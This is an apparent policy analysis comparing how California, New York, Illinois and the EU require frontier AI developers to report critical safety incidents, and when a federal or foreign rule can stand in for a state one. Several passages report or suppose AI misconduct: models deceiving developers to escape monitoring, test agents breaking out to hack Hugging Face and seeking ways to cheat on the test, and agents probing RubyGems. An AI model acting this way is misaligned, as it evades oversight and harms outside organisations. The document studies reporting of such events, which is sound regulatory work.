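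OpenAI's letter may have led to the clause, but the evidence is circumstantial. The clause seems to have appeared within a month of the letter, Lehane and Newsom both used the phrase "compliance pathway", and Newsom's administration helped shape the bill. In the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, thanked the governor for "working with us to refine the legislation". OpenAI had not endorsed SB 53, but Fortune (2025) quoted the company as saying it was pleased that California had created "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government".

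None of this shows that the letter caused the clause. The recognition clause is not among the more than a dozen changes that the committee's September analysis lists as made to satisfy opponents. Those changes include dropping the audit requirement and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. In the industry objections that the committee reprinted, three trade groups complained about the 15-day deadline, the size of the fines and the treatment of trade secrets, but did not ask for federal recognition. The governor, who wanted federal standards and had vetoed Wiener's previous AI safety bill, also had his own reasons to want such a clause.

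### Use so far

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. In May, Counsel Stack's copy of the codified section still had the clause's original wording. At that time, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a page on submissions under the act from Cal OES, the state's emergency office, quoted the state duty to send internal-risk summaries and directed readers to the bill for more information.

It is unclear whether the office had designated a federal standard, or begun to, by December 2026. It had few to choose from at the start, since Newsom's signing message referred to the absence of both a comprehensive federal framework and national safety standards. Unless the office designates a standard, the clause has no effect, and a developer must report critical safety incidents under California's own rule regardless of what it reports to federal officials.

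## New York, Illinois and the federal rules they could accept, 2026

New York adopted its own version of California's clause within six months. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would revise it, and she signed the revised act on March 27, 2026. Most of the changes followed SB 53, according to *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, a comparison of the two states' laws by the law firm Cooley. Legislators adopted California's main definitions, dropped a requirement for annual independent audits and added a clause on federal incident reporting. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

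### A copy for New York

The clause is in section 1422 of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and most of it works like California's. A new office in the Department of Financial Services may designate federal documents, and each developer chooses whether to follow them instead of the state rule.

But a developer that uses the federal route must also send the office a copy of every critical safety incident report that the federal standard requires, "concurrently with sending them to federal authorities". The office could then include those incidents in the annual summary it must produce from 2028. California may never see a report that goes to a federal agency, so Cooley understates the difference when it describes New York's clause as mirroring California's approach, although it does mention the copies. The copies should stay confidential, because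 the act's public records exemption covers any incident report submitted to the office under the section. A large developer that failed to send a copy could face a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations.

The office would receive only the reports that the federal standard required, and none about kinds of incident that the standard left out. The CFTC handled such gaps in foreign capital rules by still requiring some American notices. New York's clause has no equivalent, but the office has a general power to make rules and may consider requiring more information after an incident. A developer using the federal route would probably still have to meet any such requirement, because federal compliance satisfies only the basic duty to report in subdivision three of section 1422.

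The reference to subdivision three also preserves developers' duty to send the state summaries of risks from internal use. California's clause covers everything in "this section", which works there because that duty is in a different section. New York's legislators put the duty in section 1422, next to incident reporting, so California's wording could have let a federal rule on incidents excuse developers from sending the summaries too.

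New York and California could also disagree about whether to accept the same federal rule. New York requires a report within 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident has occurred, while California allows 15 days from discovery. A ten-day federal deadline would be stricter than California's but much looser than New York's.

### Illinois adds audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The act, now Public Act 104-0538, defines critical safety incidents the same way as the other two states and has a 72-hour reporting deadline, like New York's. It also requires large developers to undergo annual independent audits, which no other state had required. Most of the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the framework and audit duties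 begin a year later.

Section 17 sets out which federal documents the state's emergency management agency can designate. A document must meet "all of the following conditions":

- its standards for reporting critical safety incidents are substantially equivalent to the act's, or stricter;
- it is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the act;
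- it requires large developers to undergo independent audits of their catastrophic risk assessments and their incident reporting, with requirements substantially equivalent to the act's, or stricter.

(The statute lists four conditions, but one of them only confirms that the document need not require reports to Illinois, so no document could fail it.)

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
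| What federal compliance can satisfy | The incident-reporting section | The subdivision on incident reports | "This Act" |
| Must the federal document require audits? | No | No | Yes |
| Agency's power | May designate, by regulation | May designate, by regulation | "Shall designate", on its website |
| Copies of federal reports to the state | No | Yes | No |
| State deadline for most incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

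Illinois has the hardest conditions for a federal document to meet. Although the word "shall" makes the state sound more willing than the others to accept federal rules, the agency can designate only documents that meet those conditions.

### Two readings of section 17

Law firms have described section 17 in two ways. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) takes the duties one category at a time. It describes the California and New York clauses as limited to incident reporting, and Illinois's as also letting federal compliance satisfy the framework and audit duties. A reader might conclude that a federal rule on incidents could replace Illinois's incident duty, and a separate federal rule on audits could replace its audit duty.

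Wilson Sonsini and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* say a federal standard must meet all the conditions. On their reading, a standard without audits does not qualify for any purpose.

The text supports the cumulative reading. The phrase "all of the following conditions" is hard to read any other way, and each condition refers to "the law, regulation, or guidance document" in the singular. Separate federal rules on incidents and audits would therefore probably both fail to meet the conditions, though the agency might treat two closely connected regulations as one document.

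Morrison Foerster's reading is more helpful on what happens after the agency designates a document. The developer is then "deemed in compliance with this Act to the extent that" it meets the federal standard. Read literally, "to the extent" refers to how fully the developer meets the federal standard, not to how much of the Illinois act that standard covers. A developer that met the federal standard in full would be deemed to comply with the whole act, including duties with no federal counterpart. One such duty requires large developers to give safety employees an anonymous way to report dangers. It is hard to believe that legislators meant to waive this for any company that followed a federal rule on incidents and audits.

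A more sensible interpretation is that federal compliance satisfies only the state duties that the federal document also addresses. This is close to Morrison Foerster's description, in which the developer complies with the "relevant state requirements". The choice of interpretation matters most for framework publication, which section 17 doesn't expressly require the federal document to address. On the literal reading, Illinois law would let a developer stop publishing a framework even if no federal rule required one.

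The act is drafted too loosely for a short phrase to settle the question. For example, another provision exempts any employee report "made under Section 30" from public disclosure, but the whistleblower protections are in Section 20.

The audit condition is also broader than Illinois's own audit requirement. Illinois requires audits of compliance with section 10, which covers frameworks, transparency reports and internal-risk summaries. To qualify, a federal document must also require audits of incident reporting, which Illinois covers in section 15. A federal law that copied Illinois's audit requirement word for word might therefore not qualify. The agency could get around this by reasoning that a framework has to describe how the developer responds to incidents, so an auditor who checks compliance with the framework will examine some of the same conduct.

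The condition also affects companies that Illinois does not require to be audited. A frontier developer with annual revenue of $500 million or less must report incidents to the state but does not need an auditor. It still could not use a federal incident rule unless that rule required audits of larger companies.

### One incident under three clauses

Suppose that in 2027 a federal rule requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to CAISI, the federal center that tests models, within 72 hours of reasonably believing one has occurred. The rule uses the states' definition of an incident, includes their 24-hour warning for imminent danger and is meant to detect catastrophic risk. It does not require audits.

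California and New York can designate this rule, and in this example they have, but Illinois cannot. A developer has opted in wherever it can. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, the developer concludes that its model has been deceiving it to escape monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Nobody is in immediate danger. The table shows what the developer must send.

| Recipient | Without recognition | With the three clauses |
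|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Report by 9 a.m. Thursday | Report by 9 a.m. Thursday |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Report within 15 days | Nothing |
| New York's office | Report by 9 a.m. Thursday | Copy of the federal report, sent at the same time |
| Illinois's emergency management agency | Report by 9 a.m. Thursday | Report by 9 a.m. Thursday |
| Illinois's Attorney General | Report by 9 a.m. Thursday | Report by 9 a.m. Thursday |

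The developer still has to write to four of the five offices. It saves more on legal work, because its report has to satisfy two sets of reporting rules (federal and Illinois) instead of four. Even that saving is modest when the rules are this similar. It would be larger if the federal rule defined an incident differently but a state still accepted the rule as equivalent.

Illinois's position is defensible because incident reporting depends on companies admitting their own failures, and an auditor may find an incident that a company left out. The condition also gives federal officials a reason to require audits if they want their rule to replace the state's. But Illinois could have let a federal rule replace the duty to report incidents and kept its own audits, which would have continued much as before because they cover a different section of the act.

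Refusing the federal rule preserves Illinois's access to reports. If the federal government added suitable audits and the agency designated the rule, Illinois would lose that access, because section 17 does not require that the state receive copies. New York's clause is better designed in this respect, since it lets the state recognize the federal rule and still get the information.

### The Illinois bill that named the EU code

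Another Illinois bill, SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have recognized far more. A developer would not have been liable for "critical harms" that it had not caused intentionally or recklessly if it had published and followed a safety protocol and published a transparency report. The bill defined critical harms as disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in property damage.

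A developer that had produced a similar protocol could also have met the publication requirements in either of two other ways:

- by agreeing to be bound by the safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, the article on codes of practice;
- by making an agreement with a federal agency that let the agency evaluate its models and release information about evaluations of models already available to the public.

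Separately, a developer that complied with another state's "substantially similar" frontier safety framework would have counted as complying with the whole act.

The first two routes closely resemble what OpenAI asked California to accept in August 2025. SB 3444 was somewhat stricter, because the developer needed its own protocol and the federal agreement had to allow some disclosure. But the developer only had to have "produced" the protocol. A developer that agreed to be bound by the EU code apparently would not have had to publish its protocol or show that it had followed it.

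SB 3444 did not require developers to report incidents to the state. It would have recognized outside rules for frameworks and transparency reports, duties that California and New York left out of their clauses. Recognition would also have had different consequences, because the bill dealt with liability. After a disaster in Chicago, an injured resident might have lost a lawsuit because the developer had agreed to follow a European code. A state could accept documents prepared under foreign rules without limiting its residents' right to sue, and the bill would have been easier to defend if it had done so.

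The frontier law that Illinois enacted, SB 315, has no such liability shield, and its section 17 accepts only federal documents. It is unclear whether legislators ever voted on SB 3444. That bill's clause on other states would have been its easiest part to apply to incident reporting, since Illinois and New York now have almost the same definition and deadline. As enacted, neither state's law accepts a report made under the other's.

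### No federal document qualifies yet

As of December 2026, no federal document appears to meet the conditions in any of the three states. The nearest candidate is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft bill released in June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that large developers would have to report critical safety incidents to CAISI, which would also write voluntary standards. The draft would also have preempted state laws on the development of AI models for three years.

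The sponsors then turned the frontier safety provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it on July 23 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill was referred to two House committees that day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) and had seen no further action by September. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, someone will have to reintroduce it.

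The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is similar enough to the state laws to compare with them. Developers would have to report incidents within 72 hours of having reason to believe that one had occurred, as in Illinois. The reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security instead of CAISI. The definition of an incident is broader than the states' and would include the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control, even if nobody was hurt.

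If the bill became law without its preemption clause, it should therefore qualify easily in California and New York. A developer that opted in would take on more than the state laws require. If someone stole its model weights without hurting anyone, the developer would have to report the theft to the Commerce Department and send a copy to New York's office, though New York's own rule might not require a report. If the developer failed to report the theft, it would also violate state law.

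The state offices would have to be careful about how much of the federal act they designated, because in New York and Illinois failing to meet a requirement of the designated law violates the state act. Besides incident reporting, the FRONTIER Act contains registration fees, audits and other duties, so a state that designated all of it might turn a late federal fee into a state violation. California and New York could avoid this by designating only the incident-reporting provisions, but Illinois would also have to include the audits.

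Whether the bill would satisfy Illinois is less clear. The bill requires annual audits of large developers, but these cover compliance with the developer's framework and may not extend to its incident reports. Like California, Illinois defines a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million. The bill's definition instead requires more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI-related spending over the previous three years. A developer with $600 million in annual revenue and $400 million in AI spending over three years would therefore need an audit under Illinois law but not under the federal bill. The agency would have to decide whether a federal audit rule could be "substantially equivalent" if it left out some of the companies that Illinois covers.

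Agreements to let federal agencies test models are weaker candidates. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that an executive order in June established voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. New York and Illinois list the same kinds of federal document as California, and their lists probably exclude a contract with one company. A published set of testing procedures might count as a guidance document and could have the right purpose, but testing a model before release is different from reporting what goes wrong afterward.

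### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, the White House announced an accord with leading AI companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

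The six companies in the Accord are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they have since agreed to hire external auditors by December 31 and set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

The Accord's announced commitments include audits but not incident reporting, the reverse of the hypothetical federal rule. They would not qualify in any of the three states, because each requires standards for reporting critical safety incidents. It is also doubtful that a voluntary agreement signed by companies is a federal guidance document.

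The control standards due in January could change this if a federal agency published them and they included incident reporting. New York and California might then be able to designate them even if they remained voluntary, since both states accept guidance. Illinois might object that a voluntary document does not "require" audits, which is a condition of its clause. That problem would disappear if the government made the Accord binding. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering doing so.

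### If Congress preempts the states

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would take the decision about recognition away from the states. It would bar them from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits, or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. A state might argue that the word "new" exempts obligations already in force, but the summary suggests that the sponsors did not intend this.

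The bill most likely to qualify under the state clauses would thus also make those clauses unnecessary. Section 9 would preempt California's incident rule and also its duties to publish frameworks and transparency reports, which its recognition clause leaves untouched. Without section 9, the federal law could replace only the incident rule, and only after the state office had designated that law and a developer had opted in. If Congress later lengthened the federal deadline to 30 days, California would have to revoke the designation and return developers to its own incident rule, which it could not do under preemption.

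Under preemption, state attorneys general could still opt in to receive the federal incident reports and summaries of internal risks. Those who did could also sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. The federal penalties would apply to all frontier developers, while California's penalties for missed incident reports apply only to large developers. An attorney general might therefore receive more reports and be able to seek larger penalties under preemption than under California's recognition clause.

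States would lose the power to set stricter rules. Roll Call reported that Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the June draft would turn today's minimum for state AI laws into "a federal ceiling". His objection also applies to the FRONTIER Act, and in one respect more strongly, because section 9 has no three-year limit.

### Preemption by implication

Congress could also pass a frontier AI law that did not mention state law. A court might still find that the federal law displaced a state's by implication, because a company could not obey both, because the state law obstructed Congress's aims, or because federal regulation was so thorough that it left states no room to regulate.

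Morrison Foerster argues that recognition clauses make such a ruling less likely. If a developer can meet its state duty by following an equivalent federal rule, it has less reason to complain of conflict or duplication. The firm calls the clauses a possible "safety valve" and says they could also influence whether Congress decides it needs an express preemption clause.

The argument is sound, but the clauses become less useful as the conflict between state and federal rules grows. A state can designate only a federal rule that is about as strict as its own. If Congress deliberately chose a 30-day deadline to spare companies hurried reports, none of the three states should designate it, and a developer could argue that their shorter deadlines obstructed Congress's purpose. The California and New York clauses also do not address conflicts over frameworks. And if a court found that Congress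 had left states no room to regulate, a state's willingness to recognize the federal rule would not help.

New York's copy requirement might conflict with federal law. If a federal rule prohibited developers from sharing incident reports that contained classified information, New York would still require them to send the state a copy. New York lets developers redact the documents they publish, but its recognition clause has no similar provision for copies of incident reports. A federal rule that allowed developers to send a redacted copy would solve the problem. California's clause avoids the conflict only because it doesn't require developers to send the state anything.

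So far these arguments are mostly theoretical. Wilson Sonsini wrote in July 2026 that the federal government had not challenged the California or New York laws. The firm thought Illinois's law might be more exposed to a challenge because of its annual audits, although it was far from clear that the administration would bring a case.

### OpenAI's revised position

OpenAI's approach to state law had changed by the summer. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, dated July 15, Lehane (2026) praised all three state laws and urged other states to pass similar ones. Lehane calls this "reverse federalism", in which states create a common standard by copying one another and Congress then builds on it. The common elements would be safety frameworks with public risk assessments, incident reporting and independent audits.

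To deal with duplicate rules, OpenAI asked California in 2025 to treat a signature on another document as compliance with state law. In the 2026 essay, Lehane instead asks for laws similar enough that a company can follow all of them with one set of practices. Similar laws are also easier to recognize, as the SEC found when Canada adopted international accounting standards. But they don't reduce the number of recipients for incident reports. If ten more states copied New York's reporting rule, a developer would have to send ten more reports after each incident, unless those states also agreed to accept a report filed elsewhere.

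Lehane still wants national legislation, with federal experts in charge of testing the most advanced models. The essay calls the Obernolte–Trahan proposal "a productive step forward" but does not say whether federal law should preempt state law or let states decide what to recognize. It also does not mention the EU code that OpenAI had asked California eleven months earlier to accept. It proposes that US legislation become the foundation for a global framework.

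## Could another country's incident reports be accepted? The rules compared in December 2026

A developer whose model causes an accident in both California and France may have to report it in both places, because the three state clauses accept only federal documents. A clause that also accepted foreign reports would be easy to draft, but it is harder to establish whether two countries' rules cover the same events and whether a report filed under one would meet the other's deadline.

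The EU is the obvious regime to test because its rules bind many of the same companies. Article 55 of the AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. They must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The Act doesn't define that phrase in days, but the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), does. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, consider the voluntary Code an adequate way to show compliance.

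### The duties side by side

The state columns follow the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the New York State Legislature's *Section 1422* (2026) and the act published by the Illinois General Assembly. The EU column shows the position of a developer that has signed the Code.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Theft of or tampering with weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control; deception of the developer outside a test | Same | Same | Harm to which the model contributed, directly or indirectly; under the Code, also a serious cybersecurity breach |
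| Required harm | Death or injury for theft and loss of control; for deception, only materially greater catastrophic risk | Same | Same | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; or breach of fundamental rights obligations. None beyond the breach itself for cybersecurity |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days from learning of the model's involvement |
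| Imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Content | Date, why it qualifies, short description, any link to internal use | Same | Same | Seven items at first; root cause and related patterns later |
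| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records law | Same | Same | Confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the Act |
| Follow-up | Optional amendment | Same | Same | Updates every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

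All three states apply these penalties only to large developers, while the Commission can fine any provider of a model with systemic risk. The amounts also differ greatly. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, 3% is $600 million.

The EU also regulates more companies. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the EU covers more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any state law. A developer whose model is too small to fall under the state laws might have to report only to the EU.

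Under the Code, a signatory must normally send its first report within:

- two days, for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days, for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes cyberattacks and the removal of a model's weights by an intruder or by the model itself;
- 10 days, for a death;
- 15 days, for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations.

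A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. Three of these deadlines match the ones in Article 73 of the AI Act for high-risk systems. The five-day deadline has no counterpart there, and its legal basis is weaker. The Act defines a serious incident by a list of resulting harms, which does not include a cybersecurity breach. Under the Code's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail over any competing interpretation. A developer that has not signed the Code could therefore argue that it need not report a break-in that led to none of the listed harms. The European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents (2025) does not resolve this, because it leaves out the Article 55 duty.

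### Is each report early enough for the other side?

A developer that meets New York's 72-hour deadline also meets California's 15-day deadline, but the reverse isn't always true. California could therefore accept reports filed on New York's schedule even if New York refused reports filed on California's. The EU is harder to rank because it has four deadlines, one of them shorter than New York's. The table assumes that all the deadlines start at the same moment.

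| Event | EU deadline | In time for California? | In time for New York and Illinois? | Would a 72-hour state report be in time for the EU? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Yes | No | Yes |
| Death | 10 days | Yes | No | Yes |
| Serious harm to health or property | 15 days | Yes | No | Yes |

A report filed on the last day that California allows would meet the EU deadline only in the fourth row. The time left for forwarding also varies among California's "yes" answers. If developers reported only to Brussels, on the last day the EU allows, the AI Office would have 10 days to forward a report of a cybersecurity breach (15 − 5) but none for a report of a serious injury (15 − 15).

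The reporting periods should start close together, though not always at the same moment. A reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough to start New York's 72 hours, but a developer in California might argue that it "discovers" an incident only once it is sure.

No EU deadline is short enough to replace the states' 24-hour warning of imminent danger. Even if one were, a state should keep its own warning for the sake of local responders.

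The contents are easier to reconcile. A first EU report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of the model's involvement, the developer's response, and anything the developer recommends that the authorities do. To satisfy a state office, the developer would need to add little more than a sentence on why the event qualifies under state law and another on whether internal use of the model was involved, though the report would usually reach New York too late. A state report need not identify the victims or describe the developer's response, and any later amendment is optional. New York's reports would therefore contain too little for the AI Office, although they would usually arrive in time.

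### Stolen weights, and a model that deceives its developer

Suppose a developer has signed the Code and released its model in all four jurisdictions. At 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, its security team finds that an outsider has copied the model's weights. The thief has not used them, and nobody has been hurt.

None of the three states requires a report of a theft of model weights that has hurt nobody. The category for harm from a catastrophic risk does not cover a person copying the weights, however valuable they are, because a catastrophic risk involves the model itself doing something, such as helping to create a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

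This gap was deliberate. According to the California State Assembly, legislators narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to those that result in harm. This is awkward for theft, because it is most useful to learn that someone has stolen a dangerous model before they use it.

Under the Code, the developer must report the theft to the AI Office by March 6. If it had not signed the Code, it might argue that the Act requires no report, and the Commission would have to argue in response that the theft was "serious harm to property" or led to another listed result.

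Now suppose that on the same morning the developer also discovers that the model has been giving false accounts of its actions during ordinary internal work to escape monitoring. This behavior shows materially greater catastrophic risk but has caused no harm so far.

This is a critical safety incident in all three states. The developer must report it to New York and Illinois by 9 a.m. on Thursday, March 4, and to California by March 16.

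The EU does not require an incident report, because none of the listed harms has occurred. The Code would classify the event as a "near miss", meaning a serious incident that could have happened but did not. A developer that later reported a serious incident would include any near misses that seemed connected to it. The AI Office might hear of the deception sooner, because the Code separately requires developers to update their confidential safety reports on a model when the case for its safety weakens, though that duty has a different purpose from incident reporting.

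| Jurisdiction | Weights stolen, no injury | Deception outside a test, no harm yet |
|---|---|---|
| California | No report | Report by March 16 |
| New York | No report | Report by 9 a.m., March 4 |
| Illinois | No report | Report by 9 a.m., March 4 |
| EU | Report by March 6 under the Code; doubtful under the Act alone | No report |

The answers are opposite, so neither definition contains the other, but the two overlap. If the model escaped its developer's control and caused someone's death, all four jurisdictions would require a report. If a chatbot's bad medical advice led to a single death with no loss of control, the EU would require a report within 10 days, while the states normally would not require one at all.

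A state office that judged the EU rule as a whole might still call it equivalent because it lists more harms and requires fuller reports. I would be reluctant to accept that judgment if it ended the state's own reporting duty, because deception is the only category in the state laws that gives officials a warning before anyone is harmed. A safer clause would accept EU reports only for incidents that both regimes cover and keep the state duty for the rest, much as Article 73(9) of the AI Act does with other EU laws.

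### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing some of its models for cybersecurity skills when they left their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident itself. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported, citing Politico, that the incident fell outside California's disclosure rules.

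On the public facts, that is clearly right for three of the four categories in SB 53. The categories for stolen weights and loss of control require a death or injury, and nobody reported one. Nothing suggests damage on the scale required for the catastrophic risk category.

The deception category is less clear. It requires no injury, and its exception for tests covers only those designed to elicit deception, whereas OpenAI's test measured hacking ability. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, wrote that the models were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on the test. A regulator could ask whether that amounted to deceiving OpenAI to subvert its controls, and whether it showed materially greater catastrophic risk. But the developer makes that judgment first, and if it decides the incident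 doesn't qualify, it does not have to file a report. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so a similar incident in 2027 would raise the same doubt there, and the developer would have 72 hours to resolve it.

OpenAI reported the incident to the EU's AI Office. The Code treats a cyberattack as a serious cybersecurity breach, so a signatory would have had five days to report it. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones.

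One reason for doubt is that the Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before its release, except testing in real-world conditions. Most of the agents in the July test ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had not released, according to *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026). An incident involving only unreleased models would be a harder case for the Commission. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers were contesting the Act's reach.

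The two regimes therefore have different weaknesses. California's law applies to a sufficiently large model before its release, but most of the law's incident categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. The EU's law covers lesser harms but may not apply to a model that is still being tested.

If California could designate the Code and a developer opted in, California's usual terms would make a failure to follow the Code a violation of state law. The developer would then have to report an incident like July's, but only to Brussels. If California also adopted New York's copy requirement, it would receive the report too and learn of an event that its own law might not cover. Recognition can therefore increase what a state learns, if the state keeps its own reporting duty for deception.

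### What OpenAI left out

A state that relied on EU reports would also depend on how companies interpret EU law. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had not filed incident reports on two other events. In one, independent researchers said OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempt. In the other, OpenAI's agents had used a German-language website as a makeshift discussion forum.

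Euractiv suggested that OpenAI might be reading "serious incident" narrowly, and noted that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be. That seems fair, since neither event obviously caused one of the harms in the Act, and a company can omit an event in good faith. But for a state office that had given up its own reports, not receiving a report would matter more than why the company omitted the event.

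Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described an EU inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organizations. Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), says the AI Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and requested information about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The office has had its enforcement powers only since August, so it is too early to judge how well it will use them.

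In August, OpenAI asked California to close part of the gap by extending SB 53 to models in training or evaluation and requiring developers to monitor them for conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose its confidential information. If legislators also required developers to report such conduct, California's rule would move closer to the Code's category for cybersecurity breaches. Darren Kimura, the head of an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra cost could protect established firms from smaller competitors, though he thought the safeguards might still be necessary. California's legislative session was then in its final days, and The Next Web reported that it was unclear whether the changes would pass in time.

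### One filing or several

The best argument for a single filing is that the people who write incident reports are often also trying to contain the incident. In the first three days, a security team may have to find out what the model did, shut off its access and warn the victims. Writing four reports with different forms and definitions takes time from that work, and the reports may contradict one another as the facts change.

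A single recipient can also spot patterns across developers' reports. If five developers each report one odd case of deception to a different authority, the pattern may go unnoticed. This benefit depends on everyone choosing the same recipient, because the records would be as scattered as before if each developer reported only to its home authority.

California's own record may contain few incidents. Its first annual summary is due on January 1, 2027, according to *Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's list of agency reports. The summary could omit the July incident, the best-known AI incident of the year, if nobody reported it or if the Office of Emergency Services decided that it did not qualify. Hugging Face could have filed a report as a member of the public, but the office would still have to apply the same definition to it.

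The case for filing directly is strongest in an emergency. If a model helps someone release a pathogen in Chicago, officials in Illinois need to know within hours, and the AI Office cannot provide the emergency response. The 24-hour warning is for the most urgent cases, but it does not catch all of them, because a developer may not realize at first that people are in danger when a local official with the same facts might.

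In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out laws like SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect many governments to want incident reports when models cause serious harm within their borders. That suggests a rule based on where the harm occurs. A state could accept a foreign filing for an incident abroad but require a direct report if its own residents were hurt. This rule would be hard to apply to a stolen or deceptive model, which has no obvious location.

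Carnegie's report also lists the triage of incident information among the choices that California must make early, and it says the state will need to ensure that developers report enough about serious incidents. Accepting fuller EU reports would give a small state office more information but make triage harder, because the reports would also cover events the office has no reason to investigate, such as breaches of European fundamental rights law. The office could require copies only of reports that concern catastrophic risk. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the report, now works at the Office of Emergency Services, so the advice may well reach the people making these choices.

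The last objection is that a state that accepted EU reports would depend on them and could lose them through events it did not control. The Commission might adopt a narrower reading of "serious incident", or a European court might hold that the Act does not apply to unreleased models. The state could withdraw its recognition, but only after noticing that the reports had stopped.

### Who may pass a report on

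If a developer files only once, the authority that receives the report must be able to share it. CIRCIA and NIS2 both make access to the information a condition of accepting reports filed elsewhere. The AI laws have very different rules on such sharing.

California's office and Attorney General may send incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies". Illinois has a similar list, and neither list mentions another state or a foreign government. New York's office may send reports to "other governmental entities" after considering factors such as the severity of the incident and the need to coordinate. "Other governmental entities" is broad enough to include California's office, and perhaps the AI Office in Brussels.

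Narayan argues that New York could use this freedom to share frontier AI reports with other states, without new legislation, through a platform that financial regulators already use for confidential material. The idea suits New York because its AI office is part of the Department of Financial Services. Using this platform would also save the states the years it might take to build a new secure one.

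The proposal would be of limited help with recognition. If New York sent California a report, California would have the information, but the developer would still have to file a separate report there. It is also unclear whether California and Illinois could send reports in return, so most of the sharing would go one way. And a financial platform for US states would not by itself connect them to Brussels.

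Keeping shared reports confidential is another problem. New York exempts the reports it sends to other governments from its public records law, but it cannot control another state's law. California's exemption covers reports submitted under the state's own reporting section, so it might not cover a copy sent by New York or the AI Office. Someone could then ask a court to order the copy's release. Reports sent to Illinois are better protected because its exemption covers any critical safety incident report submitted to the agency or the Attorney General.

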